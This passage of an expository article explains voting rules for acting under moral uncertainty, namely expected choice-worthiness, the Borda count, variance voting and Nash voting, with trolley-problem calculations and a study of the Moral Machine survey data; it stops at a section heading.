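# Voting among ethical theories in sequential decisions: Borda, Nash and variance voting

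## Ethical theories as voters in decisions that unfold over time

Voting among ethical theories is a way to decide what to do without knowing which one is correct. Each theory gets a vote weighted by how likely it is to be true, and the agent takes the winning option. Philosophers developed the idea for single choices and borrowed much of it from the study of elections. Machine learning researchers later applied it to agents that act step by step, where the result of one vote changes which votes come afterwards.

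The uncertainty here is about morality rather than facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the money would do but not whether she has a duty to give it away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. *Moral Uncertainty* treats this kind of uncertainty as normal for anyone who thinks about ethics, because equally thoughtful people disagree about ethics and people tend to be overconfident. In psychological research the book cites, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

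### Why hold a vote

The simplest policy for someone in Alice's position is to follow the most probable theory. MacAskill and colleagues call this My Favorite Theory and raise two difficulties with it that any voting rule should also have to face.

The first concerns hedging. Susan, a doctor, has a drug that could help a human patient or a chimpanzee, and she thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare does or doesn't matter morally. Favouring either patient is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while dividing the drug between them is slightly wrong on both. Dividing it seems sensible, but no theory she takes seriously ranks that option first, so a rule that follows a single theory can never select it.

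The other difficulty with following one's favourite theory is that the result can depend on how theories are counted. Suppose Sophie gives 60% probability to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, and 40% to a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, and under it she should kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, although she should still kill under both versions of utilitarianism. A weighted vote avoids this reversal because the two versions together still have 60% of the vote.

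Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, hold that moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what a person ought to do. On this view, a wrong action is still wrong even if the person sincerely doubts that it is. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Jane, a diner who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally and thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but is not sure. The risotto is better on one view and worse on none, so it seems plain that in some sense she should order it. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that anyone unsure about ethics can also be unsure about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on at every higher level. They reply that no human being has doubts at infinitely many levels, so there is always some level at which the person can act. This reply stops the regress but does not settle which of several competing voting rules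 is right.

### Credence and choice-worthiness

Every such vote uses two quantities. A *credence* is the probability that an agent, or the agent's designer, gives to a theory being correct; the credences sum to one. *Choice-worthiness* is how good an option is according to one theory. The options can be single acts or whole plans of action, and which of these is used matters a good deal when choices come in sequence.

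Theories differ in how much information they give about the choice-worthiness of options. An *ordinal* theory only ranks options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example, in which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. Any numbers that preserve the order represent such a theory equally well. A *cardinal* theory also gives the relative sizes of the gaps. Utilitarianism can do this through its judgements about risk. If saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two others, then the gap between saving nobody and saving one is as large as the gap between saving one and saving two.

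Even a cardinal theory does not fix its zero point or unit. If the function W represents the theory, so does kW + c, for any positive number k and any number c, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The choice between these functions makes no difference within one theory, but it causes problems when someone adds the numbers of two theories together.

### Expected choice-worthiness and the problem of units

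Adding them together is nevertheless the obvious thing to try. *Maximising expected choice-worthiness* (MEC) treats moral uncertainty exactly as standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts. For each option a, with Cᵢ for the credence in theory i and Wᵢ for its choice-worthiness, the agent computes

C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a)

and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule wherever the theories share a common scale. Often they do not share one. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty and utilitarianism demands it, but nobody can say for which of the two more is at stake. The philosopher John Broome, in conversation with one of the book's authors, called the problem "devastating".

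*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) shows the damage with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for X people. The agent can switch it to another track, where it will hit one bystander. Under utilitarianism, every person harmed counts, so switching is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. Under deontology, which judges acts by rules, only harm that the agent causes counts here, so switching is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0.

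If there are five people on the track and the agent has a credence of one half in each theory (figures chosen here for illustration), switching scores ½(−1) + ½(−1) = −1 and doing nothing scores ½(−5) + ½(0) = −2.5, so the agent switches. Measuring deontology's values in a unit one tenth the size makes switching worth −10 under that theory and leaves doing nothing at 0. The theory's preferences are unchanged, but switching now scores −5.5 against −2.5 for doing nothing, so the agent lets the trolley run on. With X people on the track, the agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above 1/X on the first scale and above 10/(X + 9) on the second. For five people, the change of unit raises the threshold from 20% to about 71%.

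Ecoffet and Lehman got the same shift when they trained simulated agents on the two versions, and they point out that there is no fact of the matter about which version is correct. They allow that a common scale may exist and just be hard to find. Human experts might supply one by stating values directly or by judging cases from which a researcher could infer the exchange rate. Ecoffet and Lehman recommend using MEC to merge theories that share a scale into a single "virtual" theory, and keeping the vote for the rest.

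That vote should follow a principle they call *proportional say*, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the units in which it measures value. The principle points towards elections, because a ballot's weight doesn't depend on the scale a voter uses to measure her preferences. It is compatible with several electoral systems because "influence" can be defined mathematically in different ways, and most of the dispute in the literature is over which definition to use. MacAskill and colleagues add a reason to think that voting is easier with ethical theories than with people. A person can misreport her preferences to sway the result, but the decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options. This advantage holds if the votes are taken directly from the theories, but it can fail if each theory's votes come from a learning program that is rewarded for winning.

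### When choices come in sequence

Most of the philosophical work imagines a single decision among finished outcomes, but a learning agent chooses individual actions. In Ecoffet and Lehman's simulated trolley problem, the agent moves around a small grid one step at a time, going up, down, left or right. It "throws the switch" by standing on a particular square when the trolley reaches the fork, after moves that have no moral significance of their own.

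The standard model for decisions that unfold over time is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. An ordinary MDP also has one reward function, which scores each step, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman replace that function with a separate choice-worthiness function for each theory.

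A theory then needs a way to value an action whose consequences arrive later. Its *Q-value* is the total choice-worthiness it expects from taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy from then on:

Qᵢ(s, a) = expected value of Wᵢ(now) + γWᵢ(one step later) + γ²Wᵢ(two steps later) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. Ecoffet and Lehman set it to 1, so later steps count in full. The policy in this definition is the agent's, which the theories determine jointly and no single theory controls.

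Ecoffet and Lehman give a two-step example, a version of the trolley problem in which a large man stands near the track. Pushing him onto the track would stop the trolley, but a guard protects him, so the agent must first lie to the guard. The numbers below are made up for illustration. There are five people on the track, and every action is certain to have its effect.

| | Lie, then push | Lie, then hold back | Walk away |
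|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Lying and then holding back is pointless, because it harms the same five people as walking away and adds a lie. Give utilitarianism a credence of 0.4 and deontology 0.6, and suppose for the moment that their scales are comparable, so that a weighted sum can decide each step. Once the agent has lied, holding back scores −2.3 and pushing scores −3.1, so holding back wins. Because utilitarianism will lose this second vote, its correct Q-value for lying is −5. At the first step, walking away therefore wins with −2.0 against −2.3 for lying.

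Suppose instead that each theory values the lie as if its own preferred action would follow. Utilitarianism then puts lying at −1, because it assumes the push will follow, and deontology puts it at −0.5. The weighted sum is −0.7, so lying wins easily. At the next step the agent does not push, so it ends up lying without pushing, the only course that neither theory gives any reason to choose.

This mistake is called the *illusion of control*. It is built into Q-learning, a standard training method, because the update formula treats the next action as the one the learner itself rates best. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories' values this way, their agent lied and then failed to push under many combinations of credence and stakes. The mistake almost disappeared when they computed each theory's values from the action the agent actually took next. They ran each variant only once, so this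 is only a demonstration, but the arithmetic above shows that the mistake does not depend on chance variation in training.

A designer can avoid forecasting later votes by holding a single vote on whole policies before the agent acts. MacAskill and colleagues' definition of an option allows this, since a plan can be an option. The obstacle is the number of policies to vote on. With four actions in each of only ten states, there are 4¹⁰ policies, more than a million.

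How often the agent votes can matter even more when the vote is random. Suppose the agent picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follows it. Suppose also that a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours an action that all the others regard as a catastrophe. If the agent draws once to choose a whole policy, the risk is one in a thousand. If it draws again at each of a thousand steps, and the action is always available, the probability of drawing that theory at least once is about 63%. Ecoffet and Lehman raise this as an objection to random voting in general, and they doubt that drawing only once would solve the problem in practice. Many teams would deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every revision of the credences would seem to require another.

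### The double trolley problem

The running example below is another variant from Ecoffet and Lehman. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley and harms him; redirect the trolley onto a side track where two people are standing; or do nothing, in which case the trolley hits X people.

| | Push the man | Redirect onto two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
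| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Utilitarianism again counts everyone harmed. Deontology again counts only harm that the agent causes, and it gives more weight to pushing the man than to redirecting the trolley. This is in line with the traditional doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm caused as a side effect. For any X above 2, then, utilitarianism ranks pushing first, redirecting second and doing nothing last, and deontology ranks them in the opposite order. Redirecting is second for both, and it has the same appeal as Susan's split dose.

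If the numbers did share a scale, MEC would choose this compromise. With five people on the track and even credences, redirecting scores −1.5 and each of the other options scores −2.5. Redirecting wins for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%, but multiplying deontology's row by ten moves that range to roughly 77% to 97%. A good voting rule should be able to select the middle option without depending on an arbitrary unit.

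The three main candidate rules are the Borda count, which scores options by their place in each theory's ranking; variance voting, which rescales every theory's values to the same spread before adding them; and Nash voting, which gives each theory a limited budget of votes to spend over a whole episode. They will be judged on four problems. An irrelevant alternative is an option the agent never chooses but whose presence changes which of the others wins. Tactical voting occurs when a theory's votes are aimed at securing a result and no longer reflect how much each option matters to it. A rule has the flaw called No Compromise if it can only select some theory's favourite, so that in the double trolley problem it never redirects the trolley. The last problem is instability, which arises because the policy determines the Q-values, which in turn determine the votes that set the policy, so a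 learning agent may cycle between policies or never settle on one.

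## Borda count and variance voting for a single choice, 2013 to 2020

A theory that only ranks options cannot be included in a credence-weighted sum, because it assigns the options no values to multiply by a credence. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) proposed combining such theories with the *Borda count*, a voting method that converts each voter's ranking into points. He published the argument in *Mind* in 2016 and extended it in the 2020 book with Bykvist and Ord.

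### From rankings to points

Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option that ranks below it and loses one for every option that ranks above it. The agent multiplies each theory's points by her credence in the theory, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total:

B(a) = C₁B₁(a) + C₂B₂(a) + … + CₙBₙ(a)

Bᵢ(a) is the number of options below a in theory i's ranking minus the number above it. With three options and no ties, a theory's first choice gets 2 points, its second 0 and its third −2. Subtracting the number above matters only when there are ties. It makes each theory's points sum to zero, so ranking two options level can't increase a theory's total.

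MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. If she calls a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. She has credence in three theories, which give these points:

| | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
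|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deontology | 31% | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | −0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

The retrial wins easily. Julia would convict under both My Favorite Theory and *My Favorite Option*, the policy of choosing whatever is most likely to be best. She would condemn an innocent man because of a one-percentage-point difference in probability, even though she thinks convicting him is 65% likely to be the worst option and is certain that a retrial is at least second best. Both policies go wrong because they use only the top option in each ranking.

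### Updating Consistency

Many specialists in voting would instead compare Julia's options two at a time and look for one that beats all the others, known as a *Condorcet winner*. The retrial is a Condorcet winner because it beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%. (Its Borda total is the sum of those two margins, 0.30 and 0.38.) A *Condorcet method* is a voting method that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues call these methods the gold standard of voting theory but reject them as a way to handle moral uncertainty.

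An agent who hears a new argument may become more confident in some theory and vote again. *Updating Consistency* requires that this not make the verdict worse according to that theory. More exactly, if a theory ranks option a above option b, and the agent's rule already puts a above b, then raising her credence in that theory, while lowering her credences in the others in proportion, must leave a above b.

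The book's counterexample concerns Jane, a military commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, go in moderately armed without a first strike, or go in heavily armed. Then she hears new arguments for the last theory in this table:

| | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, no strike, heavy arms |
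| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, factory, no strike |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, no strike, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, no strike, heavy arms, hospital |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | no strike, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

No option beats all the others, so a Condorcet method needs a further rule to choose a winner. The Simpson–Kramer method, which is simple and popular, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Before the update, that option is heavy arms, which loses to "no strike" by 10/16 to 6/16. After the update, heavy arms loses to "no strike" by 14/20 to 6/20, and bombing the factory wins because its worst defeat is 11/20 to 9/20. Yet thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, the theory that Jane now finds more credible, ranks heavy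 arms above bombing the factory.

Other methods have the same fault. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that every Condorcet method can fail the corresponding test for elections.

Under the Borda rule, the same update changes the winner from bombing the hospital, which the newly favoured theory ranks last, to heavy arms, which it ranks second. The rule always passes the test. If a has a higher Borda total than b, and theory i ranks a above b, then a stays ahead of b when the credence in theory i rises. This is because each option's new total is a weighted average of its old total and its points under theory i, and both are higher for a than for b.

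Updating Consistency covers one verdict at a time. Sequences of choices raise a separate problem, which Johan Gustafsson pressed against these rules in 2022.

### A compromise that needs a fourth option

Any rule that gives fixed points for each place in a ranking passes, including both Borda and My Favorite Option, which gives a point for first place and nothing for the rest. MacAskill and colleagues single out Borda from these scoring rules by adding a condition they call *Cancellation*, which says that if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be better than the other, then all the options are equally good choices.

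They admit that Cancellation is open to doubt. If an agent is split evenly between two theories with exactly opposite rankings, the middle option looks attractive because neither theory ranks it last, but Cancellation makes all the options tie. They answer that preferring the middle option is equivalent to risk aversion. Since they are neutral about risk when they maximise expected choice-worthiness, they think the agent should be neutral here as well.

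The double trolley problem has this form whenever X is above 2, with redirecting in the middle of both rankings. If p is the agent's credence in utilitarianism, pushing scores 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, doing nothing scores 2 − 4p, and redirecting scores 0 whatever p is. The agent pushes if p is above one half and does nothing if p is below one half. Redirecting never wins outright, and it ties with the other two options only when p is exactly one half.

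The next step is a constructed example, with no source in the literature. Let X be greater than 3, and add a second side track with three people on it. Utilitarianism ranks redirecting onto three people just below redirecting onto two, because one more person is harmed. Suppose that deontology does the same, and still counts it as better than pushing. The points are now:

| | Push the man | Redirect onto two | Redirect onto three | Do nothing |
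|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Deontology | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 6p − 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 − 6p |

Redirecting onto three people can never win, since redirecting onto two always scores two points more. But adding that option raises the score of redirecting onto two from 0 to 1, so redirecting onto two now wins for every credence in utilitarianism between 1/3 and 2/3. At p = 0.6, the agent would push the man if there were one side track but redirects the trolley if there are two, even though pushing and the first side track are the same in both cases.

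So the Borda rule can select a middle option, but in this problem it does so only when an irrelevant alternative, a worse compromise, is also available. By Arrow's theorem, every rule based on rankings alone has to violate some condition of this kind, unless a single theory decides everything. Still, it is odd for the case for compromise to depend on whether a worse option is available.

### Copies, measures and hidden sizes

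MacAskill and colleagues discuss a related problem, which they credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie. Sophie can do nothing, switch a trolley onto one person, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which here ranks switching first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One treats switching and pushing as equally wrong, and the other ranks switching above pushing. Switching wins with 0.5 points to 0.4 for doing nothing. But if she can flick the switch left or right with the same effect, and these count as two options, doing nothing wins with 0.6 points to 0.5 for each way of switching.

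They fix this by giving every option a size, called its *measure*, with the measures summing to one. An option's score under a theory is then the total measure of the options below it minus the total measure of those above it. When flicking the switch is split into two options, they share the measure of the original option, so switching wins again.

The measure works for copies, but it doesn't remove the oddity in the four-option trolley problem, where the extra option is worse than its neighbour rather than a copy of it. Suppose that pushing and doing nothing have a measure of 1/3 each, and the two side tracks share the remaining third equally. By the same kind of calculation as before, redirecting onto two people still wins for credences between 3/8 and 5/8. This range is narrower than before, but it still exists only because of the second side track.

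In 2019, the philosopher Christian Tarsney doubted that such a measure could be defined in any natural way without making the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation. Sophie's case supports him. If pushing has measure c, a calculation again constructed for this example shows that switching beats doing nothing only when c is greater than 2/7. Her choice between those two therefore depends on how much of the space of options goes to pushing, which she won't do either way. She still has to choose a measure before the method of MacAskill and colleagues can keep copies of an option from affecting her choice.

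Tarsney's other, deeper objection is that the Borda rule assigns sizes to the differences between options, even though it is supposed to respect theories that only rank them. Each step down a ranking loses the same number of points, as if the steps were equally large. In the trolley problem with one side track, redirecting onto two people is 2 points ahead of doing nothing under utilitarianism. Adding the second side track widens the gap to 4 points. Tarsney had already argued in his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), that this way of counting is arbitrary unless the rankings reflect underlying differences in size. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, lists moral uncertainty among problems where the judgements may be "intrinsically ordinal", which makes strength of preference irrelevant. If that is right, there may be no such underlying differences.

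A defender can reply that the points measure a theory's influence on the decision, not how good the options are according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues say this when they combine Borda scores with the values of other theories, because treating the scores as choice-worthiness would mean pretending that a ranking contains more information than it does. A defender can also derive the rule from Updating Consistency and Cancellation, neither of which refers to how much better one option is than another. Cancellation is the weak point of this second reply, because the book defends it by analogy with risk neutrality, which is an attitude to the size of such differences. Someone who thinks a ranking contains no information about size has little reason to accept the analogy.

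Tarsney proposed returning to head-to-head contests and using the *McKelvey uncovered set*. Roughly, option A covers option B if A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other option. The agent may choose any uncovered option. This method needs no measure, and Tarsney argued that it mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods.

In the double trolley problem, though, the compromise of redirecting the trolley onto two people would never win outright under a Condorcet method. With only two theories, the more credible one wins every head-to-head contest on which they disagree. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6, pushing beats every other option by 0.6 to 0.4, so any Condorcet method must select it. This holds with one side track or two, so the irrelevant alternative no longer affects the result.

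### Variance voting

Some theories only rank the options, but utilitarianism also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. With ten people on the main track, the utilitarian gap between redirecting and doing nothing is eight times the gap between pushing and redirecting. The Borda rule discards this information. Variance voting keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within each theory and changes only the unit they are measured in.

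The idea goes back to an unpublished manuscript of 2013 by Owen Cotton-Barratt, and MacAskill's thesis gave it a chapter. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, set it beside its rivals. For each theory the agent works out the mean μᵢ of its values over the options, and then the variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean:

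σᵢ² = [(Wᵢ(a₁) − μᵢ)² + … + (Wᵢ(aₙ) − μᵢ)²] / n

The square root σᵢ is the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by σᵢ gives every theory a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The agent then chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of these rescaled values:

V(a) = C₁(W₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + Cₙ(Wₙ(a) − μₙ)/σₙ

Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has a variance of zero, so the agent leaves its values as they are, and they cannot affect the choice.

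Ted Lockhart, an early writer on moral uncertainty, proposed equalising the range instead of the variance, so that every theory's best and worst options lie equally far apart. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all options into two groups. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony up to saving 10 billion lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. If the two theories have the same range over all possible decisions, lying to a murderer to save her family is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. She should then refuse to lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Equalising the variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because nearly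 all its options lie at one end of its scale or the other. This gives it a large variance for its range, so the rescaling compresses it.

### What equal say means

The argument for variance voting appeals to *equal say*, the idea that equally credible theories should have equal influence. Andrew Sepielli, a critic of Lockhart's rule, pointed out that fairness is owed to people, not theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness can't show how two theories really compare. They appeal to it only when there is no fact about how the theories' units of value compare, and any other choice of unit would favour one of the theories.

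They give the example of average and total utilitarianism, which value a population's average and total well-being, respectively. If an agent sets the scales equal in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision about population, because the real world contains billions of people. If the agent sets them equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism dominates.

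Cotton-Barratt gave a geometric definition of equal say. With two options, a theory can be plotted as a point on a plane, with the value it assigns to the first option on one axis and the value it assigns to the second on the other. A theory that is indifferent lies on the diagonal line where the two values are equal, and it has no influence on the decision. A theory has more influence the further it lies from that line, so theories have equal say when they are equally far from it.

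The same holds for n options in n dimensions. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the theory's mean value, so the distance to it is

√[(W(a₁) − μ)² + … + (W(aₙ) − μ)²] = √n · σ

For a fixed number of options, setting the distances equal is the same as setting the standard deviations equal, and so the variances.

A second argument for equalising variance adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that a voter is decisive when every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Theories have credences instead of ballots, and outcomes can improve by degrees, so a theory's power is measured by how much the expected outcome improves, by that theory's standards, when its credence rises slightly. The starting point is complete uncertainty about how credence is divided among all possible theories. Theories have equal say if this improvement is the same for each. To give the improvement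 a unit, the definition also requires the agent to measure it on the same rescaled values she uses to decide. Cotton-Barratt proved that equalising the variance is the only method that meets both requirements.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, and it depends on the assumptions behind each definition. Under other assumptions that they also consider reasonable, the first approach can lead to equalising the range or the average distance from the median, and the second can lead to equalising the average difference between pairs of options. Equalising variance is the only method that follows from both approaches, and it follows from the assumptions they consider most natural in each.

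### Stakes that disappear

In the double trolley problem, variance voting can choose the compromise without a fourth option. This calculation is constructed from the values given earlier, with X = 10 and a credence of one half in each theory. Utilitarianism's values are −1, −2 and −10, with a mean of −4.33 and a standard deviation of 4.03. Deontology's are −4, −1 and 0, with a mean of −1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.70.

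| | Push the man | Redirect onto two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, rescaled | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology, rescaled | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Weighted total | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Redirecting wins, and would win at any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%. Multiplying deontology's row by ten doesn't change these limits, whereas under MEC a change of unit moved the whole range. The compromise does well because both theories rate it much closer to their best option than to their worst. The Borda rule can't take this into account because it uses only the rankings, and redirecting is second in both.

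The rescaling also largely removes the effect of how many lives are at stake, which an agent might want to keep. Suppose the number of people on the main track rises from ten to ten million. Utilitarianism's values spread out, but their standard deviation grows too, so the rescaled value of doing nothing falls only from −1.407 to about −1.414. The credence in utilitarianism at which redirecting overtakes doing nothing falls only from 22.9% to 21.7%.

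With two options the effect is complete. If a theory gives the better option the value h and the worse one the value l, its mean is (h + l)/2 and its standard deviation is (h − l)/2. The better option's rescaled value is therefore

[h − (h + l)/2] / [(h − l)/2] = 1

and the worse option's is −1, for any h and l. In the original trolley problem, where the agent can only switch or do nothing, utilitarianism casts the same vote with five people on the track as with five million. The agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above one half. Variance voting, the Borda rule and a simple weighted majority all coincide here, and none of them has any stakes sensitivity.

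This holds when the agent takes the variance over the available options, as MacAskill and colleagues cautiously advise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a wider comparison set. The insensitivity arises because the rule gives theories equal say in each decision separately, so a theory can't count for more when the stakes are high.

### Theories of different kinds

Many agents will have some credence in theories that only rank options and some in theories that also measure how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues show that combining the measuring theories first and then entering the result in a Borda vote with the others violates Updating Consistency, though this procedure seems natural.

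In one example, a theory with credence 4/9 only ranks the options, in the order A, B, C. Two other theories share a scale. One has credence 2/9 and values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and the other has credence 3/9 and values them at 0, 10 and 20. Together these two favour C, with a joint credence of 5/9, so C wins the final vote. If the agent drops the theory with credence 2/9, the remaining credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and A wins. Dropping that theory therefore leads to the option it values most.

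They tentatively prefer a single step, in which the agent rescales Borda scores to the same variance as the other theories' values and adds everything up at once. According to the book, Tarsney pointed out in correspondence that a similar reversal arises when the agent is also unsure about the facts and averages each theory's values over the possible facts before rescaling. They favour fixing this by taking one expectation over facts and theories together. The drawback is that this overrides any theory's own rule for handling risk, such as judging an act by its worst possible result.

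Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, thinks there are many more than two kinds of theory. A theory might only divide acts into permitted and forbidden, or recognise infinite values, or measure good on several dimensions that don't reduce to one. He tentatively defends combining theories in several stages as the least bad approach, which MacAskill and colleagues reject.

### Borda voting on the Moral Machine data

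Philosophers invented all these cases and the credences in them. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) tried the Borda rule on real responses from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey in which 1.3 million people from 233 countries and territories judged dilemmas about a self-driving car with failing brakes. In each dilemma the car could stay on course or swerve, and somebody would die either way. The study was limited to the 51,122 people who had taken part only once and answered all 13 of their dilemmas.

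Nobody had asked these people which ethical theory they believed, so the researchers inferred their credences in six principles from their choices. Three were forms of utilitarianism: minimising deaths among all sentient beings, minimising human deaths, and saving the most years of human life. The other three were forms of deontology. Agent-centred deontology puts sacrificing the car's occupants before involving pedestrians. Patient-centred deontology does the same, and also forbids swerving when that sacrifice isn't possible. Contractarian deontology protects pedestrians who are crossing legally. The researchers based a person's credence in each principle on the share of her choices that clearly fitted it. They then divided the 100 seats of an imaginary parliament in proportion to the credences, once for each individual and once for the population average.

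Each member gave 1, 0 or −1 to each of the two options, with 0 for cases on which the member's principle had no clear implication. Kuilman and colleagues compared the result with a majority vote and with My Favorite Theory by counting how many of the six principles each decision respected and how many it violated. Borda voting appeared to do better on average. But the counts varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle in every condition, and the researchers declined to claim a significant advantage. Sampling error was negligible with so many responses, but they thought a significance test would be misleading when the principles themselves were so open to question.

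The design could not have shown much about the Borda rule in particular. With two options there is no middle option to rescue and no irrelevant alternative to add, and Borda amounts to a majority vote that allows abstentions. The credences are also doubtful. One choice could fit several principles, so two similar principles could both collect credence from the same behaviour. If a utilitarian and a deontological principle each fit 80% of a person's choices, for instance, they get half the seats each. Adding a second, nearly identical utilitarian principle gives the utilitarian side two-thirds, although the person's choices are the same. (The figures are constructed.)

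Kuilman and colleagues warn about how a designer formulates the principles. To count years of life, they had to assume that every child was 10, every adult 35 and every senior 60, and that everyone would otherwise live to 85. On those figures, saving one child preserves 75 years of life and saving two seniors preserves 50, so this principle favors the child, while the principle that counts human deaths favors the seniors. They left out virtue ethics because they could not reduce it to features of the scenarios, so the parliament does not represent anyone who holds it. They add that a system which learns a principle from data may learn the wrong one. For example, it might treat "halfway across the crosswalk" as the meaning of "crossing legally", and the vote would then protect the wrong people even if it was counted correctly.

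## Nash voting: theories spend a vote budget over an episode, 2020 to 2021

The Borda count and variance voting use a single vote to choose from a list of options, each treated as a complete outcome. A learning agent has no such list because it chooses one small move at a time. Ecoffet and Lehman, in a paper circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, let the theories vote on every move but gave each theory a limited supply of votes for the whole *episode*, meaning one full run of the task. A theory that votes heavily on one move has fewer votes left for the others, so its voting strategy has to prioritize the moves that matter most.

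*Nash voting* is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The players here are the theories, and each tries to maximize its own total choice-worthiness over the episode. The name doesn't refer to the Nash bargaining solution, another idea from the mathematician John Nash that philosophers have applied to moral uncertainty.

### One round of voting

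Every theory begins the episode with the same budget, whatever its credence. At each step, each theory casts a vote on every available action. The vote can be any number, and a negative number is a vote against the action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

chosen action = the a with the largest C₁V₁(s, a) + … + CₙVₙ(s, a)

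Here Vᵢ(s, a) is theory i's vote on action a in state s. The agent then deducts the cost of each theory's votes from that theory's budget. In their conference talk, Ecoffet and Lehman worked through one round between two theories that had already spent different amounts:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 20% | 80% |
| Budget before the vote | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 |
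| Vote on switching | −2 | 1 |
| Cost of the votes | 3 | 1.5 |
| Budget after the vote | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Doing nothing gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2, and switching gets 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent switches. Theory 1 has spent most of its remaining budget on a vote it lost, and gets none of it back. Its votes also used up its budget at the same rate as theory 2's, although they counted for a quarter as much.

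If a theory's votes would use more than its remaining budget, the agent shrinks them all by the same factor until they use exactly what is left, and the theory has no votes for the rest of the episode. Continuing the constructed example, suppose theory 2 casts the same votes at the next step. They would use 1.5, but only 0.6 is left, so the agent cuts them to 40% of their size, −0.2 and 0.4. Theory 2 then has no influence on later decisions in the episode, despite its credence of 80%.

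The budget also deals with the problem of units. If a designer multiplies all of deontology's values by ten, the voting strategy that yielded the most choice-worthiness before still yields the most, so the equilibria stay the same. Under MEC, the same change could reverse the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman think there is a strong case that Nash voting satisfies proportional say, because the theories get equal budgets and each can spend its budget however serves it best.

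### What a vote should cost

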